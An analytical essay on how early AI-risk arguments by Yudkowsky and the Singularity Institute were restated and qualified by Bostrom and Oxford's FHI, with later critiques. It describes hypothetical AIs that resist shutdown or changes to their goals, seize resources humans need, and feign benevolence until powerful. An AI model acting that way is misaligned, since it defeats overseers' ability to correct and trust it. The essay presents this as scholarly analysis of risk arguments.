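# How academic formulation qualified and narrowed early claims about AI risk

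## Who made the claims, and how claims can differ in strength

People who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be disastrous for humanity have made claims of very different strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post listing his positions, that "the default case of FOOM is an unFriendly AI". FOOM is a nickname for a very fast intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI until it far exceeds human ability. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals are not reliably good for humans. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) concluded in *The Superintelligent Will* that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share the values people associate with wisdom, such as concern for others. A superintelligence is an AI that reasons far better than any human.

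Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried about the same kind of machine, but Yudkowsky's sentence makes the stronger claim. A reader could accept Bostrom's sentence and still think disaster quite improbable. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's has to think that, once an intelligence explosion starts, a good outcome depends on somebody having done unusual work beforehand. Philosophers at Oxford restated much of the early case between 2008 and 2014, and people still disagree about whether they kept the defensible part, conceded too much, or understated the danger.

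The pairing is a little unfair to both sides. Yudkowsky said at the top of his post that he would leave off many disclaimers to keep the points memorable, whereas Bostrom was writing for a journal and thanks three anonymous referees. Yudkowsky could also be cautious. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he, Shulman and colleagues wrote that they did not see it as their job to foretell whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. Bostrom, in turn, made stronger claims than his mildest sentence. He thought that a superintelligence that cared only about calculating digits of pi would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources. So it is at best roughly right that early claims were bold and later ones careful, and the claims have to be compared one by one.

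### The two institutions

Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to the institute, its original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that this was wrong, and the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humans and stay that way as it improves itself. Its staff worked outside the universities, through self-published papers, blog posts and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the conference in December 2012, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month. MIRI (2013) told its supporters that it had chosen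 such a bland name partly because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded "partisan". The institute has not softened its position since. It now describes human extinction as the default outcome and calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the problem of giving AI safe goals.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Anders Sandberg, a member of FHI, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible". AI was one concern among several until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the AI chapter was becoming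 unmanageable. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong that year to work on AI safety. By Sandberg's account, FHI "formalized many discussions" already under way among people worried about AI. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

These groups overlapped. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Singularity Institute, lists Bostrom as a member of the institute's advisory board from 2004. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and his "default case" post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that FHI had started. The restatement came from sympathetic colleagues who were not trying to make the case look weak, which is one reason to take its qualifications seriously.

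The main texts are these:

- June 2001: Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for AI with benevolent goals.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an update on what those goals should be.
- August 2006: Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in draft. The chapter came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.
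- 2008: "The Basic AI Drives", a conference paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems.
- 2008: *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. MIRI republished the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- 2010: the short overview by Yudkowsky and colleagues.
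- May 2012: Bostrom's paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, with the orthogonality thesis (roughly, high intelligence can go with almost any goal) and the instrumental convergence thesis (roughly, very different goals give reasons for similar intermediate steps).
- 2013: Armstrong's "General Purpose Intelligence: Arguing the Orthogonality Thesis", in *Analysis and Metaphysics*.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

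### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with some other goal. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Getting steel is then an instrumental goal, because paperclips are made of steel. So is staying switched on, because the machine can't make paperclips when it's off. An agent has no reason to pursue an instrumental goal once it stops helping with the other goal. If plastic clips counted just as well and cost less, the machine would no longer have a reason to get steel. But it would keep making paperclips even if nobody had a use for them, because making them is its final goal.

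Instrumental goals therefore come and go as the machine learns more, while the final goal tends to stay put. Bostrom argues that the machine would usually have reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because a later version that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them. (He allows exceptions, for instance where an agent gains by letting others see that it has changed its goals.)

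The distinction matters because it explains how a machine could harm people without malice. If the paperclip machine harms people, it is because they are using material it could turn into paperclips, or because they might switch it off. A modest final goal may not make the machine much safer. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still gather resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time that there were 32, as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value.

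### Four ways to weaken a claim

Nearly all the differences between the early and later texts are in their qualifiers, the words and clauses that limit a claim. The table adds each of the four kinds of qualifier to the same unqualified claim, and the last column shows what would prove the result false.

| What changes | The sentence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All advanced AIs will take resources that humans need. | One advanced AI that leaves those resources alone |
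| Quantity | Some advanced AIs will take resources that humans need. | A whole history of advanced AI in which none does |
| Modality | All advanced AIs could take resources that humans need. | One advanced AI that is unable to |
| Condition | All advanced AIs will take resources that humans need, unless their designers prevent it. | One advanced AI that leaves them alone although nobody took precautions |
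| Scope | All superintelligences without rivals will take resources that humans need. | One superintelligence without rivals that leaves them alone |

A claim gets weaker as its scope narrows from "all" to "most" to "some". "Many" doesn't specify a proportion, so it could describe a thousand designs out of a billion. Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence by writing that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, but in the formal thesis immediately below, he writes "many intelligent agents". The second claim is weaker, so a critic and a defender can each quote the one that suits them.

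A claim is strongest when it uses "will", weaker with "probably", and weaker still with "could". Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a broad range of AI designs "could cause human extinction", which is weaker than the "default case" of two years before. "In principle", which Bostrom uses in the orthogonality thesis, is weaker than an ordinary "could" because it sets aside whether anyone knows how to build such an AI.

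The words "if" and "unless" make a claim conditional. Omohundro defined his AI drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Yudkowsky's sentence about the default case applies only if a FOOM happens. How much a condition weakens a claim depends on the facts as well as the wording. "Unless their designers prevent it" greatly weakens a warning if prevention is easy and customary, but barely weakens it if nobody knows how to do it.

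The scope of a claim is the part most easily lost in retelling. Bostrom's passage about an AI that spreads through space gathering resources without limit concerns what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition. He writes that agents competing with others of similar power may find expansion not worthwhile, and that the strategic complications are ones "we do not currently fully comprehend". Without the singleton condition, the passage would read as a prediction about AI in general, which he did not make.

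Several mild qualifiers together can also weaken a claim considerably. Suppose an instrumental goal is useful for 70 per cent of final goals and, for each of those, in 70 per cent of situations, and that an agent with reason to pursue it does so 70 per cent of the time. Each figure would justify a word like "most" or "likely", but the agent would pursue the goal in only about 34 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The percentages are invented, but the instrumental convergence thesis has qualifiers in all three of these places, so a reader who notices only the word "likely" may think the thesis is much stronger than it is.

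### Possible, likely and by default

The claims "it is possible that a superintelligence will be dangerous", "it is likely" and "it will be dangerous by default" require different kinds of evidence, even though they can sound like the same worry stated more or less strongly.

One example, or an argument that nothing rules such an example out, is enough to support a possibility claim. A single superintelligence that cared only about digits of pi would show that high intelligence can go with a pointless goal, however rare such machines were. To refute the claim, an opponent would have to show that the combination cannot exist, for example because enough intelligence always brings kindness. A claim that something is logically possible is also weaker than a claim that it is easy in practice. Bostrom notes in a footnote that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, but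 that this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

A likelihood claim is about the systems that people will actually build, so the relevant evidence is who the builders are, what they want, what methods they use and how often those methods fail. A survey of all possible minds cannot establish such a claim, because engineers do not pick a mind at random. Bostrom points out that if designers can reliably give an AI the goal they intend, then knowing who will build it and what they want allows some predictions about it. He also remarks that a superintelligence that values only digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This gives only weak support to a likelihood claim, since people regularly go to great trouble to build something useful when something useless would be easier.

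A default claim concerns what happens if nobody takes special steps. Bread left in a hot oven burns by default, and yet most loaves come out fine because bakers take them out. In the same way the default claim about AI could be true while disaster remained unlikely. The link between the two is a piece of elementary probability:

P(disaster) = P(no special steps) × P(disaster without them) + P(special steps) × P(disaster with them)

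Suppose, for illustration, that disaster follows 90 per cent of the time without special steps and 5 per cent of the time with them. If developers take the steps in 80 per cent of cases, the overall chance of disaster is 22 per cent. If they take them in only 20 per cent of cases, it is 73 per cent. The default claim is the same in both calculations. The results differ because of how often developers take the steps, which cannot be determined by an argument about the nature of intelligence.

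Evidence for a default claim has to come from cases in which nobody took special steps, or from a good theory of such cases. It also depends on which steps count as special. If ordinary testing and correction count as special, the claim is only about developers reckless enough to skip them, and few companies would admit to that. If they count as normal practice, the claim is the much stronger one that the usual way of building AI leads to disaster. Yudkowsky evidently meant something close to the stronger claim. His default case is an AI "built by researchers with shallow insights", which he contrasts with one built on deep insight and guaranteed to keep its values. He adds that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI has the right values.

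These claims are easy to confuse. Sandberg, summarising the two theses in 2024, writes that they suggest there is "no guarantee" of moral behaviour from a highly intelligent system, and that there are reasons to think dangerous behaviour is "a common outcome if systems are not designed to avoid them". The superintelligent pi-calculator would prove that there is no guarantee, but it would not show how common dangerous cases are.

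## What the Singularity Institute said, 2001 to 2010

The Singularity Institute's first long text on AI risk is hopeful, in places startlingly so. The warnings grew stronger over the next few years and then softened, at least in tone, in 2010. The practical advice changed much less. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote all six main texts from these years, so differences between them may reflect a change of mind or only a change of audience, and it isn't always possible to tell which.

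### 2001: minds without evolved drives

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the future of humanity was at stake. In explaining how, he claimed only that it was "possible" that AIs would quickly go far past the human level. His reasons included the speed of transistors and an AI's ability to rewrite itself. He thought the gains from success were as unbounded as the losses from failure.

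Much of the text concerns anthropomorphism, or expecting human traits in things that are not human. If you punch a person in the nose, he will probably want to punch you back. Yudkowsky thought that a young AI would have no such reflex and might conclude only that it should not stand in the same place again. To arrive at retaliation by itself, it would have to work out that the punch was deliberate, that the attacker meant to hurt it in particular, and that people punch less when they expect to be punched back. Humans skip this reasoning because natural selection built the response into them. In his view, natural selection also gave humans their selfishness and their tendency to abuse power, and such complicated machinery would not appear in a program by accident.

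He concluded from this that humans have reason to fear power in human hands, but that fear of "minds-in-general" was "unfounded". He saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and acquire as much material power as it could. He thought such an AI would probably become a sort of operating system for the solar system, leaving people alone until one of them tried to harm another. His conclusion was conditional on only humans being corruptible by power.

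The argument rules out only an urge to dominate as a reason a machine might seek power. The Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's plan lacks that urge but still gathers power because power would help it do good, and a machine with the goal of making paperclips would have a parallel reason. One of his own examples comes close to this point. A traffic-control AI needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model the traffic, so a vandal who removes one gigabyte interferes with its goals. Yudkowsky used the example to show that the AI would not see the loss as a personal attack. That seems right, but the AI would still have a reason to recover the memory.

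He thought AI could be dangerous. In a footnote he imagined a traffic controller that starts running over pedestrians to speed up traffic because it does not recognize that this is bad. He also wrote that "most forms" of unfriendly AI would cause a sudden extinction. This strong claim covers only AIs that are already unfriendly, and he gave no probability for them. He mentioned that Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in probability among eleven such extinction risks.

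The contents page lists possible responses, with a minus sign next to "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" (giving the technology up) and a plus sign next to "Selective Support". Yudkowsky worried that frightened people would take a larger risk to escape a smaller one. They might prefer a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction to a plan with a fixed 20 per cent risk. The first plan's overall risk of extinction is about 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.9). He also thought Friendly AI was the best challenge "to confront first", because safe AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them handle AI.

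### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who had also written about superintelligent machines, thought that Yudkowsky had left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also quoted Yudkowsky's argument that rules were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well.

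Hibbard replied that wealthy organisations, not researchers, would choose the goals, because the most powerful AIs would run on those organisations' five-billion-dollar computers rather than on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, with a government agency to monitor development, could make them choose other goals. He complained that the institute's side of the debate showed "contempt for the democratic process".

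He also had a more technical complaint. In his reading of *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI could work out what friendliness meant only after becoming superintelligent, because it would first have to know most humans very well. Until then it would learn from whatever values its programmers had given it. The guidelines also left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so an organisation could define them to suit itself.

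Hibbard has turned out to be right about who would own the computers, but that doesn't mean regulation would have worked. He compared it with the rules for cars and household chemicals. Inspectors can test a car by crashing it, but Yudkowsky came to think that no test could settle whether an AI was Friendly. The institute still took Hibbard's suggestion seriously enough to ask him to draft an enforceable regulation, which he did.

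### 2004: the hard part

The institute's tone had become more pessimistic by May 2004, when Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He thought that keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself was fairly straightforward in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and the hardest problem was designing a framework for a fixed goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

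He gave two examples. Users might press a reward button whenever an AI pleased them, and the AI might then fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. Or researchers might train an AI to make people smile, and it might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy just as well. He called wiping out humanity the "easier problem" by comparison. Someone could do it by trying out AI designs until a few pieces worked, tacking them together, and letting the result improve itself. Faster computers would make this blind search easier but would not help with Friendliness.

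The word "automatically" makes this a default claim, about as strong as any in the six texts. Two imagined machines are thin evidence for it. They can show that a sensible-sounding goal may go terribly wrong, but not that nearly all such goals do. To support the broader claim, Yudkowsky needed a further premise about human values, which the 2010 overview supplies. It says that human values are extremely complicated, and that nobody can see how complicated through introspection. If that is true, most short descriptions of what people want will leave out something important.

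Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his volition. A Friendly AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on it where those wishes agree. He admitted that the central step, getting from a readout of Fred's brain to Fred's volition, was "something complicated" that he had yet to specify. If people's wishes turned out to be too confused to work out, the young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

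The institute's plan required it to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems and launch a Friendly superintelligence before anyone else built an AI that could improve itself but was not Friendly.

### The chapter for Bostrom's book

When the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* was ready, Yudkowsky announced it as the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. Parts of it are milder than the 2004 text. Yudkowsky (2006) began by saying that the greatest danger was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly in itself, as long as the builders knew that they didn't know, and that the obvious route to catastrophe was mistakenly believing that the AI would be friendly.

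He thought such mistakes came easily and cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake less often. The experiment suggests that people who sincerely agree that AIs will be alien may still picture something like a person, though it isn't evidence about what an AI would do.

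The chapter also introduced what Yudkowsky called the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, someone reasons, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The reasoning goes straight from what an AI could do to what it would do and never asks whether the AI wants to. His first example of a serious argument with this flaw is one that readers might have expected him to defend:

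1. A sufficiently powerful AI could wipe out humanity.
2. Therefore we should not build AI.

The argument that AI will save millions of lives because it could invent the medicines leaves out a step, which is that the AI would decide to invent them. The objection that Friendly AI is impossible because any AI able to edit its own code could remove its good intentions also assumes that the AI would choose to do so. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die, and that an AI with good goals would have a similar reason to keep those goals.

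Anyone who avoids the fallacy has to explain where a dangerous motive would come from. Yudkowsky's answer, illustrated by the paperclip machine, was that the AI needs no malice, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This depends on the AI first getting the power to rearrange matter on a huge scale. Here he made a strong claim, that sharp jumps in intelligence were, in his opinion, not only possible but "the dominant probability". In the same passage, though, he said that he had no precise theory to calculate from and was unwilling to give narrow confidence intervals.

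The chapter uses a proposal by Hibbard as an example of what can go wrong. In 2001 he had proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that their builders should make this happiness the machines' basic emotional value. Yudkowsky compared this with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers had 200 photographs, half of them showing camouflaged tanks. They trained a neural network on 100 of them, and it classified the other 100 perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A machine that learned happiness from smiles might likewise pass every test and later fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

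In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. The objection is fair as a point about terminology, but the worry remains because any such system needs some way of measuring happiness, and that measure could track something else.

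### Two to the trillionth power

The chapter also argues from the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky put figures to this argument in a 2008 blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He wrote that people who ask what AIs will be like assume that AIs form a natural group, as humans do. Humans all share one brain design and would make up a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. "AI" covers nearly everything outside the dot, so he compared it to a word for "everything that isn't a duck".

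He then considered only minds that a designer could specify in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) or fewer. Each bit has two possible values, so there are more than two to the trillionth power such descriptions. A universal claim, such as "every highly intelligent mind is kind", therefore has that many chances to be false, and an existence claim, such as "at least one highly intelligent mind cares only about paperclips", has as many chances to be true. He advised against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

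Most strings of a trillion bits would not describe anything worth calling a mind, so two to the trillionth power is too high a figure, but correcting it makes little difference. If only one string in a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) described a mind, the exponent would fall from a trillion by only about 332. Even if 99 per cent of the bits had to take particular values for a mind to work, two to the ten-billionth power different minds would still be possible.

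A claim about every possible mind can still be true, however many chances it has to be false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this limit applies to every mind that runs as a program. If someone could prove that intelligence brings kindness, the number of possible minds would not matter there either. Yudkowsky's argument works against people who have no proof and are generalising from humans. He left room for such exceptions by saying that some mind somewhere has "almost any" property that is logically consistent.

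The argument also counts equally against the claim that all AIs will be hostile, and makes it very plausible that some possible superintelligence is kind. It can't support the default claim of 2004 by itself, because engineers don't pick minds at random.

In the comments, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of minds was very large but rejected Yudkowsky's biological illustration. Yudkowsky had said that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, since people and petunias at least share ATP synthase, an enzyme that has barely changed in two billion years. Goetz answered that the enzyme is only a building block, just as the word "the" appears in all English documents without making *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. He seems to be right about the petunia, but the number of possible minds doesn't depend on it. Another reader asked what Yudkowsky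 meant by a mind. That objection is harder to set aside, because a claim about all minds has no clear meaning until "mind" is defined.

### With the disclaimers off

Yudkowsky wrote *What I Think, If Not Why* in late 2008 because he and Hanson had been arguing past each other and he wanted his positions in one place. He did not try to justify them, so the post is the best place to see what he believed and a poor place to look for evidence. Three of its claims matter most for the comparison with later texts:

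- On takeoff, he held that an AI which reaches a certain point can improve itself strongly and goes through a "vast increase in capability". It is "likely" that this would look fast to a human "if it happens at all". It need not take as little as a week, because the core of the argument survives a takeoff of two years.
- On the default outcome, he held that an AI built on shallow insights improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. It then becomes clever enough to change itself without altering its goals, and whatever values it has at that point stay fixed forever.
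- On testing, he held that it gives no guarantee of the right values, and that an English sentence such as "make people happy" cannot describe them either.

The claim about speed rests on a calculation. A two-gigahertz processor runs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. The range from a week to a century is enormous to a human but narrow when measured in processor steps, and there is no particular reason why the duration of an intelligence explosion should fall within it. If one happened, it would presumably be much faster. This assumes that processor steps limit the pace. If an AI also had to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to build new hardware, human timescales would matter again.

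Hanson pointed out in the comments that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed it after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". The slower version of Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs the extra assumption that the project stays secret. Another commenter doubted that self-improvement had to snowball, since a program might learn to make its own loops run faster, apply this throughout its code, and then have nothing left to improve.

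The post announces the default outcome without a "may", but its account of that outcome says only that the AI's changes to itself "may" introduce drift. This gap is smaller than it looks, since researchers with shallow insights would probably not have given the AI the right values to begin with, but the post doesn't spell this out. It also doesn't indicate how often a careless project would end badly, either with a figure or with a word like "usually".

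His claim about testing is more modest than it sounds. He said that tests could not provide a guarantee, not that they were useless, and the tank story (if it happened) would be enough to show that they cannot. The claim supports a demand for extraordinary care only when combined with his other claim that a single misstep "could be fatal", because people routinely get by with imperfect tests where mistakes are survivable.

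### 2010: "could"

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of a few pages, makes the same case much more cautiously. Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to forecast the outcome because there would be no point in intervening if it were already settled. They said they could not be very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades. The 2006 position had been that a sharp jump in intelligence was the dominant probability, but they now wrote that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden". They acknowledged that an AI might run into diminishing returns after making the easiest improvements, though they still thought several factors pointed to a high speed.

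The Singularity Institute's argument for danger depended on a series of conditions. Humans need scarce resources such as energy to survive. A superintelligent AI with access to data networks and robots could harvest all the available energy. If using that energy for something else served its goals better than keeping people alive, human survival would become "unlikely". Some unsafe AIs might pretend to be benevolent until they were powerful, because people would otherwise destroy them. The institute concluded that a broad range of designs could seem safe at first and later cause human extinction.

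The overview was for newcomers, and its reading list referred them to the 2008 chapter for more on catastrophic risks, so its gentler wording should not be read as a retreat. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel still summed up the institute's position that same year as its "Scary Idea". But a critic would have had trouble finding a claim of certain doom in the overview.

### Build it first

None of the six texts recommends stopping AI research, although Yudkowsky, who wrote them, thought it was dangerous. His chapter for Bostrom's book explains why they don't. It sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. One group can speed up a good technology by itself, but slowing down a bad one takes a large majority, and halting it tends to require everyone, which he considered impossible. He wrote that if people keep dealing cards from a deck, they will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

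He also thought that AI would be unusually hard to control by law. Governments can guard plutonium and enriched uranium, but computers were already in people's watches and dishwashers, and the only barrier to dangerous AI was missing knowledge. He would not argue for limits on the use of supercomputers in AI research, but he said he wouldn't put much effort into fighting them either, because he didn't expect Friendly AI to need the largest machines. This was milder than his position in 2001, when he gave regulation a minus sign. If AI developed slowly, he could even imagine laws requiring researchers to publish their plans for keeping it friendly.

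Since he expected a sharp jump, he concluded that the first AI to make it had to be Friendly. One group would need to build a Friendly AI once, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He saw little to lose by preparing, because the technical work would still be useful if the jump never came.

On these premises, a more alarming view of AI was a reason to work harder on building it properly. The reasoning fails if a halt is more achievable than Yudkowsky supposed, or if nobody can solve Friendly AI in time. He had some doubts about the timing himself, and wrote in the chapter that Friendly AI was more likely to go unsolved because nobody got round to it than because it was beyond human ability.

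In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still made promoting Friendly AI the institute's main approach. They mentioned the computer scientist Bill Joy's call for global restrictions and answered that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. But they now also listed other work, including research on emulating human brains safely, models of how AI might develop, and ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an arms race won by whoever cuts the most corners on safety. They said the institute was too small to do all this itself and hoped to get others started.

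The institute kept planning to build a Friendly AI for some years. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a recent retrospective by someone who had argued with Yudkowsky about the plan, dates it to around 2013 and says MIRI gave it up mainly because of new evidence about how hard the technical problem was. MIRI called for a halt after that.

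## Why critics and insiders asked for academic versions

In the autumn of 2010, Ben Goertzel blogged about the AI he was building, and many commenters told him they hoped he would fail. They said that building it without a proof of friendliness was as good as killing everyone. Goertzel was an insider. The Singularity Institute and his own company had provided the first funding for his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008. He had once held the title of Director of Research at the institute and was still one of its advisers.

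Goertzel (2010) answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He complained that he had skimmed or read everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear logical argument for the institute's central claim. He had no official wording to copy, so he worded the claim himself, and his versions differ in strength, which rather supports his complaint. He first says that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle more or less any subject, as people can) is "highly likely" to end the human race. His fuller definition adds the condition that the builders have no design for AGI that is provably safe or close to it. Further down, he says that AGI without such a proof is "almost sure to kill us all".

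He also had to assemble the premises, from things he had heard people around the institute say:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little or no respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
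- A hard takeoff from any design that isn't provably Friendly will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted these premises. The argument depends mostly on the premise that values are fragile, since the rarity of friendly minds matters only if people who try to build one are likely to fail. He rejected that premise because human values have changed over time, take many forms and seem robust. This reply is weak, because values that changed over centuries in humans may still go badly wrong in a machine's rough copy of them. His position on takeoff was more defensible. He thought it was possible but didn't know how anyone could estimate the odds with confidence.

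Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he wrote that showing something scary is possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's ...". The difference mattered to him because anyone who believed the Scary Idea would have to stop building AGI and stop publishing theory about how to build it. He wanted people to make early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their behavior, and only then decide whether to go on or pause. He also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible, since it would depend on current physics being right and on somebody turning "safety" into an exact mathematical goal.

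Once the premises were written out, people could argue about them one at a time. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a thread on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote, one commenter argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI without it would miss endless chances to gain by cooperating with people. Someone asked how much empathy he had for *E. coli*. Another commenter brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because nobody can do everything at once. Others answered that the principle fails when one side can take the other apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces. It also fails if waiting for slow humans loses more than their help gains. These replies are good, but they assume an AI that is already powerful enough to take people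 apart.

### What Bostrom believed

Goertzel said that most knowledgeable people who had come into close contact with the institute's views did not accept the Scary Idea, and he named Bostrom, Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as examples. He cited no source, and readers asked for one. One reader recalled that Bostrom had put the chance of AI by 2100 at near 50 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI came, at about 20 per cent, which gives a combined chance of about 10 per cent.

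The figures are second-hand, and they don't settle the question even if they are right. The Scary Idea is a claim about what happens by default, so Bostrom could have accepted it and still put the overall risk at 20 per cent, far below "highly likely", if he expected most developers to take precautions.

### A request for numbers

On 1 November a LessWrong member responded to Goertzel's post. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010) asked the institute, or anyone convinced of the Scary Idea, to set out mathematically how they had come to make Friendly AI their top priority. The requested paper would compare AI with other threats to humanity, assess the downsides of slowing research, and estimate the odds of gradual development against those of an intelligence explosion. It would also consider whether a superhuman mind would be dangerous without something like advanced nanotechnology,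 and explain why most AI scientists disagreed.

A commenter recommended the institute's short overview, which had just come out. The member had already linked to it and thought it was fine for people who had never considered the subject, but that it did not answer someone like Goertzel. The member said he wanted formulas with variables, so that readers could put in their own guesses and see what followed, rather than probabilities that would survive peer review.

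One commenter objected that there were no data and would be none until the danger had passed or killed everyone. He said people had only order-of-magnitude intuitions, and he suspected that the institute kept quiet about its own because they would give opponents something to attack. Goertzel predicted that a formal version would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because uncertainty about the premises would make the conclusion highly uncertain. For example, if the chance of a hard takeoff and the chance that it would then end badly could each be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, the chance of both would be between 1 and 81 per cent.

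A reader in the same thread offered a different defence, telling Goertzel he had misunderstood. Disaster was possible, not almost certain, the reader said, and good engineers design for the worst case. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone was morally equal to killing 6.5 million people. The reader was no longer defending the claim that disaster was likely, and relied entirely on the size of the stakes. Somebody replied that if the same AI had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving everyone, the same calculation would make it a crime not to switch it on.

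### GiveWell's questions

The institute also had to persuade donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about the institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, addressed their questions. In a June post, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute the following February. He told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but that he doubted the team. He wanted to see impressive achievements, such as patents, marketable products, or publications. The institute's existing publications were in philosophy, which he considered of questionable relevance. By this standard, a philosophical restatement of the argument would not have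 helped much. The staff said that they were trying to get into academic journals, partly for prestige, and that they were wary of patents and products because general knowledge about building AGI could help somebody build an unfriendly one first. They agreed with him that a tiny probability of success did not justify giving them money, however high the stakes.

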